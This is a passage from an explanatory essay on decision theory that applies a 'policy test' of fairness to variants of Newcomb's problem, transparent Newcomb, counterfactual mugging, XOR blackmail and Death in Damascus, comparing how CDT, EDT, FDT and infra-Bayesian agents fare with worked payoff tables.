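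Other functions are possible. With a perfect predictor, Aryal and colleagues' formula reduces to F(p) = p, a rule that Neal credits to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Neal also mentions counting a forecast of one-boxing as correct whenever p is at least 1/2. The table compares these two rules with Nozick's under three assumptions: the predictor reads p without error, the second rule fills the box when p is exactly 1/2, and Nozick's rule applies to everyone whose p is strictly between 0 and 1.

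| Rule for filling box B | V(always one-box) | V(fair coin) | V(always two-box) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill it with probability p | $1,000,000 | $500,500 | $1,000 | Always one-box |
| Fill it if p is at least 1/2 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,500 | $1,000 | Toss a fair coin |
| Fill it only if p is 1 (Nozick) | $1,000,000 | $500 | $1,000 | Always one-box |

All three rules pass the policy test, because they depend on nothing about the agent except p. But they give different values to the policy of flipping a fair coin, which is the best available policy under the second rule. If a problem allows agents to randomise, it must therefore also specify F, because otherwise most policies have no defined value.

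Nozick's wording is also narrower than the last row of the table, because it covers only *conscious* randomising. Suppose two agents each one-box half the time, the first by tossing a coin and the second by acting on impulses that go either way equally often. Under Nozick's rule, the predictor leaves box B empty for the first agent, but the rule doesn't cover the second. If the predictor sometimes fills the box for the second, the two agents have the same probabilities but different payoffs. Read literally, Nozick's version can therefore fail the policy test even when policies include probabilities.

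A common fix is to drop the rule and give the predictor more power. Yudkowsky assumes that the agent either has no coin or faces a predictor who can foresee how it will land. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an online reference article, likewise objects that the rule makes the agent's algorithm matter, and supposes instead that the predictor can foresee coin tosses. The predictor then responds to what the agent will actually do on this occasion, so it no longer matters whether a coin or an argument led her to do it.

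Whether anyone could foresee the result depends on how the agent randomises. Neal thinks that a predictor who simulated the agent's thoughts would also have to simulate her surroundings, perhaps including the coin. But she might instead take one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She probably doesn't know the answer until she works it out, so the result is random to her. A predictor who could simulate her thoughts in enough detail might still work it out before she does.

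The problem must therefore specify whether the predictor foresees the result of the randomising or only its odds. An agent might decide by tossing a fair coin. If a predictor who makes no mistakes foresees the toss, she gets $1,000,000 half the time and $1,000 the other half. If he knows only the odds and fills the box half the time, independently of the toss, she is equally likely to get nothing, $1,000, $1,000,000 or $1,001,000. The average is $500,500 in both cases, but the distributions differ. If the predictor foresaw some people's tosses and knew only the odds of other people's, the problem would fail the policy test, strictly applied, even though a single function V would give everyone's average payoff.

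Nozick's second example, the blue object, can be handled without probabilities. If the list of observations includes the colour of the next object, the agent's policy is to take one box on seeing blue and both on seeing anything else. We could instead leave the colour off the list and use probabilities. Either treatment is legitimate, but we have to choose one before comparing agents, because "the same policy" means something different in each.

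Neal thinks randomising can be ignored in most discussions of the standard problem, because the usual arguments support one option or the other, and even an indifferent agent can pick one without flipping a coin.

### Judging from the record

The main mistake in applying the test is to look only at the payoffs people have received and ignore the mechanism that produces them. Even if everyone who made the same choice got the same payoff, the payoff may depend on something besides the choice. In Yudkowsky's example of two vaccines, the length of the illness can also depend on genotype.

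| | Vaccine A | Vaccine B |
|---|---|---|
| First genotype | Ill for a week | Ill for a month |
| Second genotype | Ill for a week | Ill for a day |

Everyone who took vaccine B happened to have the first genotype, so nobody has ever been ill for just a day, and A looks like the better choice for anyone.

The swap check shows otherwise. Take someone who chooses B and change her genotype from the first to the second. She still chooses B but is now ill for a day instead of a month. There is no single value V(choose B), so the problem fails. We couldn't have learned this from the record, because nobody with the second genotype has ever taken vaccine B.

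The record is just as poor a guide to who chose well. Yudkowsky doesn't think anyone is stupid to avoid vaccine B if nobody knows about the coincidence. But if people know their own genotypes and what each vaccine would do to them, those with the first genotype are right to take A and those with the second are foolish to take it, even though A makes both groups ill for a week.

The verdict would change if genotype were not a fixed fact about the person. Suppose the clinic assigned genotypes by a lottery with the same odds for everyone, after people had committed to a vaccine. Genotype would then be a chance event inside the mechanism, and V(choose B) would be an average over the two possible genotypes, so the problem would pass the test with the same table of illnesses.

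An example of Neal's shows how a record can mislead about Newcomb's problem itself. Half the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, using a method whose result the predictor can't foresee. The predictor can tell the groups apart perfectly, and he forecasts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second. He is right about 80% of the one-boxers and 80% of the two-boxers. With the usual sums, the one-boxers average $800,000 and the two-boxers $201,000, the same as with an ordinary predictor who was 80% accurate.

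Yet the policies have quite different values. Everyone in the first group finds box B full, so V(0.8) is $1,000,200, while everyone in the second finds it empty, so V(0.2) is $800. An agent who has settled on 0.8 and knows how the predictor works can deduce that the million is there before she randomises. If she then ends up taking both boxes, she receives $1,001,000, although judging by the record, taking both would cost her about $599,000 on average.

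## Transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging

When box B is transparent, what the agent sees before she chooses depends on what the predictor expected her to do, so he can pay her for how she would respond to something she never sees. The predictor in counterfactual mugging, who tosses a coin and may then ask for money, can do the same. In both problems, payoffs depend only on the agent's policy if the rules are complete, but it is easy to state transparent Newcomb in a way that leaves some payoffs undefined.

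### Three rules for filling a transparent box

Yudkowsky and Soares credit the transparent version to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). The sums are unchanged, but the agent now sees whether box B is full before she chooses, so she has four deterministic policies. She can always take only box B, or always take both boxes. She can play "tit for tat", taking only box B if the predictor has filled it and both boxes if he hasn't. Or she can be a contrarian, taking both boxes if box B is full and only box B if it is empty.

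It is no longer enough to say that the predictor fills box B if he expects the agent to one-box, because tit-for-tat players and contrarians one-box in one situation and two-box in the other. The instruction could mean at least three things:

- **Full-box rule:** he fills box B if and only if she would one-box on seeing it full.
- **Empty-box rule:** he leaves box B empty if and only if she would two-box on seeing it empty.
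- **Actual-choice rule:** he fills box B if and only if she will in fact one-box.

The table shows what each policy earns if the predictor never errs.

| Policy | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule | Actual-choice rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Tit for tat | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Contrarian | $0 | $1,001,000 | Undefined |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

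The rules lead to different outcomes only for agents whose choice depends on what they see. Under the full-box rule, the predictor foresees that a contrarian would take both boxes if box B were full, so he leaves it empty. She then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. A tit-for-tat player gets the million. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* points out that an agent who sees an empty box can take one box or both without proving the predictor wrong, because he forecast only her response to a full one.

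Under the empty-box rule, the contrarian does best. She would give up $1,000 for nothing if she saw an empty box, and because the predictor foresees this, she never sees one. She finds the million and takes both boxes, for a total of $1,001,000. In the opaque version, nobody can get that much unless the predictor errs. The tit-for-tat player now gets only $1,000, so anyone giving advice about transparent Newcomb has to say which rule applies.

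The full-box and empty-box rules both pass the policy test, because each depends only on how the agent would respond to one observation, a full box or an empty one respectively. But like Parfit's desert case, both fail the decision-determined test if we read it literally. Under the full-box rule, for instance, an agent who would two-box on seeing a full box never sees one.

### Leaving $1,000 in plain sight

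Yudkowsky and Soares use the full-box rule with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. A CDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes, as she would if the box were opaque. An EDT agent also takes both, because once she can see the million, her choice is no longer evidence about it. The predictor can foresee this, so both kinds of agent nearly always find box B empty.

The policies have these values:

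- V(tit for tat) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- V(always one-box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- V(always two-box) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000
- V(contrarian) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010

An FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind even when she can see that box B is full. When she imagines her decision function returning "two-box" for that observation, she also imagines that the predictor foresaw it and that she is probably looking at an empty box instead. If she sees that box B is empty, she takes both boxes.

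Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people think the rational choice here is to take both boxes. They reply that CDT and EDT agents would themselves precommit to one-boxing if they heard about the problem early enough. An EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether box B was full. They find it alarming that an agent should expect accurate information to harm her.

They also argue that the problem is equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver finds a man stranded in the desert. The driver rescues him, which is worth $1,000,000 to him, if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 afterwards. Similarly, the predictor provides $1,000,000 if he predicts that the agent will leave $1,000 behind after seeing the million. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* notes that the similarity is not in dispute between decision theories. Yet some philosophers think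 that the hitchhiker should pay and that the agent facing two full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the stories draw attention to different things, and that refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that we shouldn't put much faith in such intuitions. This weakens the intuitive case for two-boxing and, equally, any support that one-boxing gets from intuitions about the hitchhiker.

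### When the forecast is about the actual choice

Under the actual-choice rule, the forecast affects what the agent sees, which may affect her choice. This complicates the rule, though it may seem the most natural of the three because a predictor's job is to say what will happen. A forecast is consistent if it comes true once the predictor has acted on it. If an agent always makes the same choice, whether one-boxing or two-boxing, the only consistent forecast is that she will make that choice.

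A tit-for-tat player makes either forecast correct. If the predictor expects her to one-box, he fills the box and she one-boxes. If he expects her to two-box, he leaves it empty and she two-boxes. A contrarian makes both forecasts false, so, as Arbital notes, no predictor can follow the actual-choice rule with every possible agent. V is undefined for both policies because two forecasts are correct for the first and none are correct for the second.

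In 2010, readers of Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* disagreed about this problem on an online forum. One commenter argued that transparent Newcomb is not decision-determined and gave the example of a tit-for-tat player, named after the strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. She takes only the large box if she sees that it is full, and both boxes if she sees that it is empty. The predictor will be right about her whether or not he fills the box, so he needs some further criterion. The commenter concluded that the payoff must depend on something other than her decision.

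Drescher replied that this didn't apply to the version in his book. His predictor forecasts what the agent would do if she saw the million, for instance by simulating her in that situation, and doesn't have to forecast what she will actually do. If she would one-box on seeing the million and he leaves the box empty, he has made a mistake, even though she then takes both boxes. The commenter accepted that this seemed to make the problem decision-determined again, because the predictor runs the agent's algorithm on only one set of information. According to a further reply, Drescher's book also has a variant with two simulations. The commenter had no objection to it, as long as the predictor had a defined response to every decision.

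They disagreed about the actual-choice rule itself. One participant thought that a predictor could choose any forecast that would come true, and that if none would, he would be wrong whatever the agent decided. The original commenter answered that a problem is not decision-determined if the predictor fails for some algorithms. But tit for tat and contrarianism are policies, and many different algorithms could produce either of them. The predictor fails with every contrarian, whatever her reasons, so he isn't treating her algorithm unfairly, but the rule doesn't specify her payoff.

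A selection rule can fill the gap. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* describes one in which the predictor simulates the agent's response to one state of the box, and simulates the other state only if her choice doesn't fit the first. If he simulates the full box first, a tit-for-tat player one-boxes, so he fills the box. The contrarian's choice fits neither state, so the predictor also needs a default. If he simulates the full box first and leaves the box empty by default, all four policies earn exactly what they earn under the full-box rule. If he simulates the empty box first and fills the box by default, they earn what they earn under the empty-box rule.

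The predictor could also toss a fair coin whenever both forecasts are consistent, which would give tit for tat an expected payoff of $500,500. All these selection rules pass the policy test. A predictor would fail it by filling the box for tit-for-tat players who follow FDT and leaving it empty for tit-for-tat players who don't.

### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, a predictor who never errs tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he pays her $10,000, but only if he predicted that she would pay on tails. In the usual story, she learns about the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails and he has asked her for the money.

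She has a choice to make only if the predictor asks, so there are two policies to compare:

- V(pay when asked) = ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950
- V(refuse when asked) = $0

The problem passes the policy test. The agent's payoff depends on the predictor's forecast of her response if the coin lands heads and on her actual response if it lands tails, and both depend on the same part of her policy. Someone who pays because she can't say no to strangers has the same even chance of losing $100 or gaining $10,000 as someone who pays on principle.

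Counterfactual mugging fails the decision-determined test under a literal reading, because when the coin lands heads, the agent's payoff depends on how she would have answered a request she never receives. The problem is not action-determined either, since on heads she does nothing. If the predictor sometimes erred, paying would be worth less, and with enough errors it would be worse than refusing.

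An agent who follows CDT or EDT refuses to pay after seeing tails. Paying won't cause anything good, and it isn't evidence of anything good, because she already knows how the coin landed. An agent who follows updateless decision theory pays, because that policy looked best before she knew the result.

### Judging from before the toss

The $4,950 is an average over both sides of the coin, and an agent who has seen tails may ask why it should matter to her. If she pays, she loses $100 for nothing. She can agree that a refuser would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but it landed tails, so repeating this doesn't answer her question. She also breaks no promise by refusing, since nobody had told her about the game.

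In counterfactual mugging, the person who hands over $100 never gets anything in return, and the benefit would have gone to a version of her who saw heads. In Parfit's hitchhiker, by contrast, a man who would pay the driver gets home, so he benefits from his own policy. Likewise, in transparent Newcomb, an agent who would one-box on seeing a million is likely to see it. One-boxers argue that their choice is better because they end up richer than two-boxers, but in counterfactual mugging the same argument favors refusing, since among the people the predictor asks for money, those who refuse end up $100 richer than those who pay.

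Those who favour paying usually start from the shared premise that anyone who could commit herself before the toss should commit to paying, as a CDT agent would. They argue that a theory is inconsistent if paying on tails is rational under it before the toss but irrational once tails comes up, because the agent has learned nothing she had not already allowed for. On their view, an agent who then refuses to pay is like someone who decides to walk to the shop even if it is closed, and then turns back on hearing that it is closed.

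A critic can answer that this shows only that a commitment would have been valuable, and the agent never made one. The critic can also change the example so that the predictor asks the agent to give up a hand instead of $100, and would have saved her life if the coin had landed heads. The calculation may still favour agreeing, but it is much harder to believe that she should do so because the coin landed tails.

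A symmetric version of the game, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, was meant to meet the objection that only the actual result matters. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. He then pays $10,000 if he predicted that the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. There are now two possible requests and four policies:

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Average |
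|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent who cares only about the side that came up, and who treats her response on the other side as fixed, refuses to pay on both sides. She gets nothing however the coin lands, while an agent who pays on both sides gets $9,900.

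But this doesn't prove that she should pay in the original game. She may reason that she thinks the same way after heads as after tails, so if she pays now, she would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. That gives her a selfish reason to pay in the symmetric game, where she receives the $10,000, but not in the original game, where she doesn't. The argument's proponent accepted this and suggested asking for $200 on one side and $100 on the other, so that an agent couldn't assume her two answers would match. Even with that change, the person who pays would still get the reward, unlike in the original game.

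Another reply is that the agent can't be sure she isn't in the predictor's simulation. If she is, paying may win $10,000 for the real person. This would give even a selfish agent a reason to pay, but it assumes that the predictor runs a simulation detailed enough to contain someone who could wonder whether she is simulated. The problem includes no description of how he makes his forecast.

The policy test doesn't determine whether she should pay. Both sides accept the two values of V and agree that the predictor treats everyone with the same policy alike. They disagree about whether an agent who has seen tails should still be guided by an average that includes heads. The choice of viewpoint matters even more if the predictor replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi, counting odd as heads and even as tails. The game still passes the policy test, but the digit is fixed, so a policy of paying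 either gains $10,000 every time or loses $100 every time. The policy has an expected value of $4,950 only for someone who doesn't yet know the digit and thinks odd and even equally likely.

### Pseudocausality

The full-box rule, the empty-box rule and counterfactual mugging all fit the mathematical definition of a Newcombian problem, in which the agent's policy and her past observations determine the probabilities of what she sees next. The actual-choice rule fits only with an added selection rule. Counterfactual mugging also meets a stricter condition called pseudocausality, but the full-box rule does not.

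A course of events is compatible with a policy if the agent's actions in it are the ones the policy prescribes for what she saw. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy P such that every suboptimal policy has some chance of leading to a course of events incompatible with P.

Suppose the predictor uses the full-box rule and never errs. Tit for tat is optimal but doesn't meet the condition. An agent who always two-boxes sees an empty box, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. A tit-for-tat player who saw an empty box would also take both, so the two-boxer's behavior is compatible with tit for tat, yet her policy earns $999,000 less. Always one-boxing is also optimal, but it fails the condition too. The contrarian sees an empty box, takes it alone and gets nothing, and someone who always one-boxes would do the same on seeing an empty box. These are the only optimal policies,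 so the problem is not pseudocausal.

Parfit's hitchhiker fails in the same way if the driver never errs, because a man who would not pay dies in the desert without ever getting the chance to refuse.

In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the coin lands tails half the time whatever the agent's policy. A refuser then refuses, which an agent whose policy is to pay would never do, so the condition holds. It also holds under the empty-box rule. A contrarian policy is optimal there, and agents with each of the other three policies do something a contrarian would not. The tit-for-tat player and the agent who always two-boxes take both boxes on seeing an empty one, and the agent who always one-boxes leaves the $1,000 on seeing a full one.

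A perfect predictor therefore causes difficulty when the agent must give something up in a good situation to make that situation possible, but not when she must accept a loss in a bad situation to prevent it, as with the empty box or the blackmail letter. If she wouldn't give it up, the good situation never arises, so nobody sees her refuse. Arbital describes players who were indignant at finding box B empty. Everyone who found it full one-boxed, so the predictor was right in every case anyone could check. The indignant players were probably wrong about what they would have done with a full box, but they had no way to find out.

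A little noise repairs the full-box rule. Suppose the predictor always fills the box for agents who would one-box on seeing it full, but also fills it by mistake for a fraction ε of those who would not. Someone who always two-boxes now sometimes sees a full box and takes both, which a tit-for-tat player would never do. The problem is therefore pseudocausal however small ε is, as long as it isn't zero. The values barely change:

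V(always two-box) = $1,000 + ε × $1,000,000

If ε is one in a million, the two-boxer gains a dollar on average. One-boxing on a full box remains the better policy until ε reaches 0.999.

This tiny change matters because pseudocausality concerns what an agent could learn from experience. The condition comes from infra-Bayesianism, the theory behind the learning program that Aryal and colleagues tested. An infra-Bayesian agent who faces a problem repeatedly plans for the worst forecast the predictor might have made about her. She disregards any outcome in which her action would contradict that forecast.

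Under the full-box rule without noise, an agent considering tit for tat worries that the predictor expects her always to two-box. If he does, she will see an empty box every time and take both, so her choices will never contradict his prediction. She therefore values tit for tat at $1,000, the same as always two-boxing, and has no reason to prefer one-boxing if she ever sees a full box. With noise, she has a chance ε in each round of seeing a full box and proving the prediction wrong. If ε is 1%, the chance that she has not yet seen a full box is about 37% after 100 rounds and under 1% after 500. She can't tell the two policies apart in a single round, but tit for tat earns more over enough rounds.

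The general theorem behind this is that, in any pseudocausal problem, an infra-Bayesian agent who cares about distant rounds almost as much as near ones will do almost as well as the best policy. Such an agent pays in counterfactual mugging and acts as a contrarian under the empty-box rule. Of the transparent versions with a complete rule, she can go wrong in the long run only under the full-box rule with a perfect predictor. An FDT agent one-boxes on seeing a full box in that case too, but he knows the rule from the start, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent has to allow for forecasts that she may never be able to disprove.

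## XOR blackmail and Death in Damascus

In transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging, an agent with the right policy can expect to gain something. In XOR blackmail and Death in Damascus, she can only limit her losses. Both of these problems pass the policy test because agents with the same policy face the same odds of each outcome, though the problems can still feel unfair to her.

### A letter about termites

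XOR blackmail first appeared in Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014). In the usual version, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is greedy but scrupulously honest finds out whether the rumour is true. He also predicts, without error, whether she would send him $1,000 if he wrote to ask for it. He then sends her a letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

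- She has no termites, and she would pay.
- She has termites, and she would not pay.

"XOR" is short for "exclusive or", meaning exactly one of the two. The letter explains the arrangement and asks for the money. The predictor had nothing to do with the termites, and paying him doesn't get rid of them, whereas a payment did stop the harm in the case of the blackmailer's program. Yudkowsky, in *termite dilemma*, objects to the name because people don't normally call such an arrangement blackmail.

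Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. The owner makes a decision only if a letter comes, so there are two policies to compare.

| Policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | Letter; loses $1,000 | No letter; loses $1,000,000 |
| Refuse on receiving the letter | No letter; loses nothing | Letter; loses $1,000,000 |

- V(pay) = 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
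- V(refuse) = 0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,000

The owner's policy affects only whether she hears from the predictor, not whether she has termites. The predictor writes to 99% of the people who would pay and 1% of those who would not. Refusers are $990 better off on average because they never send him money.

Soares and Fallenstein's original story had higher stakes. An artificial agent that trades shares faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher who can predict the agent asks for $100 million on the same terms. The agent loses an average of $100.2 million if its policy is to pay and $0.6 million if its policy is to refuse.

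Under the swap check, an owner who pays because she follows EDT has the same prospects as one who pays every demand she receives. The predictor gets most of his income from people like these, but he would write just as readily to anyone else who would pay, whatever their decision theory.

Every refuser who opens a letter has termites, but she would have had them anyway, and Yudkowsky points out that she has received a free warning. The problem may still feel unfair because the termites seem like the predictor's punishment for refusing. A payer who knows about the arrangement also learns whether she has termites. If she gets no letter, she can conclude that she has them. If her house is sound, she gets the letter and pays $1,000.

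### Why EDT recommends paying

An EDT agent who has opened the letter pays. She knows that exactly one of the two statements is true, so if she pays, she can be certain that she has no termites and expects to lose $1,000. If she refuses, she can be certain that she has them and expects to lose $1,000,000.

A CDT agent reasons that paying leaves her $1,000 worse off whether or not she has termites. An FDT agent agrees that her decision can't affect the termites, but she thinks it affects whether she gets the letter. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, work out the FDT values for any risk of termites. At 1%, their formula gives −$11,000 for paying and −$10,000 for refusing. The first figure is $10 lower than V(pay) because they subtract the $1,000 even when a payer has termites and so never gets a letter, but the ranking is the same.

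Among owners who receive letters, payers lose $1,000 on average and refusers lose $1,000,000, matching EDT's figures. Anyone who surveyed those owners would conclude that paying is by far the better policy. To see why that is wrong, suppose there are 10,000 owners with each policy.

| | 10,000 payers | 10,000 refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Received a letter | 9,900, who lost $1,000 each | 100, who lost $1,000,000 each |
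| Received no letter | 100, who lost $1,000,000 each | 9,900, who lost nothing |
| Total loss | $109.9 million | $100 million |

Among letter recipients, payers are $999,000 better off on average. But the survey leaves out the 100 payers with termites, because the predictor never wrote to them. A survey of people who received no letter would be just as misleading in the other direction, since refusers in that group are $1,000,000 better off. If we compare owners whose houses are in the same condition, payers and refusers with termites lose the same amount, and refusers without termites are $1,000 better off than payers without them.

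*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes a case with the same error but no predictor. John's captors have tossed a fair coin in private and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and green with 90% probability if it landed heads. When he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He knows that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red.

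If John's policy is not to pay, a red light makes him 90% confident that he will be tortured. If his policy is to pay, he may have rigged the light himself, so it is weaker evidence of tails. In one worked version, his confidence falls to about 87%. EDT therefore recommends paying if he cares enough about that difference. Yet people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't. They see more red lights, so a smaller share of those lights are followed by torture. Likewise, a homeowner who would pay gets a letter only when her house is sound, but her policy doesn't make the house less likely to have termites.

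Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that EDT recommends managing the news, as Lewis charged. They think their own case supports this charge more strongly than XOR blackmail does, because in it John needs only to predict himself.

### What an evidential decision theorist can say

The best-known defence of EDT in cases like these is Ellery Eells's "tickle defence". Eells argued that a background cause can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she already knows those, she learns nothing more about the cause from her choice, so she has no reason to choose an act merely because it would be good news. This defence doesn't help here because the letter links the termites to the payment itself, whatever the motive behind it. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an EDT agent with perfect self-knowledge would therefore still pay.

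Yudkowsky and Soares also reject another defence, based on ratification, Richard Jeffrey's idea that an agent should choose an act that will still look best once she has decided on it. An EDT agent who knows she is going to pay still thinks paying is best. She refuses only if she is already certain that she will refuse, because then she has no way to evaluate paying. They reply that the right answer doesn't count in a theory's favour if somebody has to persuade the agent of it beforehand.

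Ahmed has a different reply to the charge that EDT is a theory for ostriches. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, he thinks the label belongs to a theory that recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, and EDT doesn't recommend that. They agree that EDT doesn't recommend the pill, but still count paying for good news as a flaw.

An evidential decision theorist can also accept all the policy values. Before any letter arrives, her policy gives her no evidence about termites, so EDT ranks refusing above paying, and she would give up to $990 to bind herself to refuse. She abandons that ranking only when she recalculates after receiving the letter, just as an EDT agent in transparent Newcomb takes both boxes after seeing the million. A CDT agent also recalculates after reading the letter, but still refuses. The case against paying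 therefore doesn't depend on judging from before the letter arrived, unlike the case for paying in counterfactual mugging, which depends on judging from before the coin toss.

### An appointment with Death

In the story that Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory, a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

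Gibbard and Harper add the details that make this a decision problem. Death works from an appointment book based on highly reliable predictions made weeks earlier. A person dies if and only if the book correctly states which city he will be in. The man knows all this, including that the book has an appointment for him tomorrow.

Levinstein and Soares put numbers on the choice. The agent values her life at $1,000, and it costs $1 to flee.

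| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

In their version, Death is a perfect predictor, so he is always in the city the agent chooses. The two cells in which she survives never occur:

- V(stay) = $0
- V(flee) = −$1

An agent who doesn't randomise dies whatever her policy is, but her payoff doesn't depend on how she reached her decision. If she stays, she gets $0 whether she calculated that fleeing is useless or simply dislikes travelling. The problem is therefore fair by the policy test, even though every policy leads to a bad result.

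A problem can also be unfair without being hopeless. In Yudkowsky's example of the bonus for choosing alphabetically, the worst outcome is receiving nothing, but two people who make the same choice get different amounts.

A hopeless problem can still be useful for comparing theories, since some policies may still have worse payoffs than others. Yudkowsky and Soares make the difference larger by valuing survival at $1,000,000 and setting the cost of fleeing at $1,000, because most people would rather spend their last night with loved ones than on a camel. An agent who stays dies but saves the $1,000.

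Levinstein and Soares also describe a version in which the agent can do better. Fleeing to Aleppo is now free, and she can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she gets to talk with the gods, which she values at $1,501. Death predicts this choice too, so climbing is worth $500 to her, while staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo are worth nothing. Death's method is the same as before, and so is the verdict of the policy test.

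### Why CDT wavers

If a CDT agent expects to stay in Damascus, she thinks Death is there, so fleeing seems likely to save her life. Once she expects to flee, staying seems better for the same reason. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, have her keep revising her expectations until the two options look equally good. With Levinstein and Soares's numbers, this happens when she thinks she is 50.05% likely to stay. She may then either stay or pay a dollar to flee and die in Aleppo. EDT and FDT agents both expect to die wherever they go, so they stay and save the dollar.

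Arbital's *Death in Damascus* adds a bet that the CDT agent loses. Suppose someone offers her a $1 ticket that pays $11 if she survives, and she must simultaneously choose a city and decide whether to buy the ticket. Her causal calculation gives her about an even chance of surviving, so she buys the ticket, but it never pays out. This is also a fair test of her policy, since anyone who bought the ticket would lose the dollar.

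CDT also rejects climbing Olympus, because wherever Death is waiting, the agent would do better in either Damascus or Aleppo than on the mountain if she could change her location without changing his. Levinstein and Soares therefore think this case counts against every standard version of CDT, however it handles the wavering.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, examines a recent version of the tickle defence, in which the agent's view of her own beliefs and desires changes as she deliberates. In Newcomb's problem, this version leads an EDT agent to take both boxes, as CDT recommends. In Death in Damascus, Khan finds that it makes EDT and CDT agree only with further, questionable assumptions.

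### When does Death speak?

The usual statement of the problem leaves out part of the mechanism. Death's warning is something the agent observes, and Arbital points out that Death can't warn everyone who is about to die. Suppose a fatal accident awaits a woman in Damascus but nothing would harm her in Aleppo. If a warning would make her flee, it would be false. Arbital considers two rules that Death might follow:

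- **Rule K:** he warns people only if they would die after the warning. The others hear nothing, but may die anyway.
- **Rule L:** he warns people only if they would die after the warning, and he spares the others.

Suppose that on any day there is a chance d of a fatal accident in Damascus and an independent chance a of one in Aleppo. Compare someone who stays in Damascus when warned with someone who flees to Aleppo. Both stay in Damascus if they hear nothing.

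| Policy | Daily chance of death, rule K | Daily chance of death, rule L |
|---|---|---|
| Stay when warned | d | d |
| Flee when warned | a + d − ad | a |

Under rule K, fleeing is worse whenever Aleppo carries any risk. A person who flees dies in Aleppo if an accident awaits her there. Otherwise, she can still die by accident in Damascus, and Death cannot truthfully warn her about it. Under rule L, the best policy is to go wherever an accident is least likely. Arbital suggests somewhere near the emergency room of a well-run hospital. A person who has just received a warning will still die there, but a person with that policy receives fewer warnings.

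Both rules pass the policy test, since each depends only on what a person would do if warned. Under either rule, the agent's policy can affect how long she lives. Death in Damascus is hopeless only if we assume, as Levinstein and Soares do, that she will be warned and will have an appointment with Death whatever her policy is.

### Dicing with Death

In a 2014 paper called *Dicing with Death*, Ahmed offers the agent a way to improve her chances. A merchant will sell her the use of a fair coin to decide which city she goes to. Death can foresee whether she will use the coin, but not how it will land. Levinstein and Soares set the price at $1 and make the journey to Aleppo free:

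- V(stay) = $0
- V(flee) = $0
- V(use the coin) = ½ × $1,000 − $1 = $499

Wherever Death waits, the coin gives the agent an even chance of going to the other city. CDT nevertheless seems to advise against using it. Whatever probability she assigns to Death being in Damascus, at least one city must seem at least 50% safe to her. By her causal calculation, going straight there is worth at least $500, which is more than the coin's $499. Ahmed takes this to show that CDT is false.

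In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu defends CDT by questioning the set-up. He argues that the story is incomplete without an explanation of how Death can predict everything except the coin, and that the intuition in favour of tossing it weakens once we consider possible explanations. The policy test requires part of the same explanation, because to compute V we need to know what Death can foresee and whether he is predicting the choice or just reading a trait that tends to go with it.

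Schwarz, in a 2017 post also called *Dicing with death*, shows how much this matters. If a CDT agent finishes deliberating with no preference between the cities, something other than reasoning has to break the tie. From her point of view, it works like another coin. Death might be able to foresee the merchant's coin, her tie-breaker, both or neither. With the sums above, the average results are as follows.

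| What Death can foresee | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $500 | $499 |
| The merchant's coin only | $500 | $0 |
| Her tie-breaker only | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

Ahmed's case is the third row, the only one in which EDT does better. Even there, Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends remaining undecided, because an agent who knows that Death can foresee her tie-breaker would rather do anything else. He concludes that no option is stable for her. Even tossing the coin is unstable, because an agent who expects to toss it thinks that going straight to Aleppo would give her the same chance of avoiding Death without the fee. Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd, and suggests that it is less obvious she should toss the coin if doing so means losing both her arms instead of paying a small fee.

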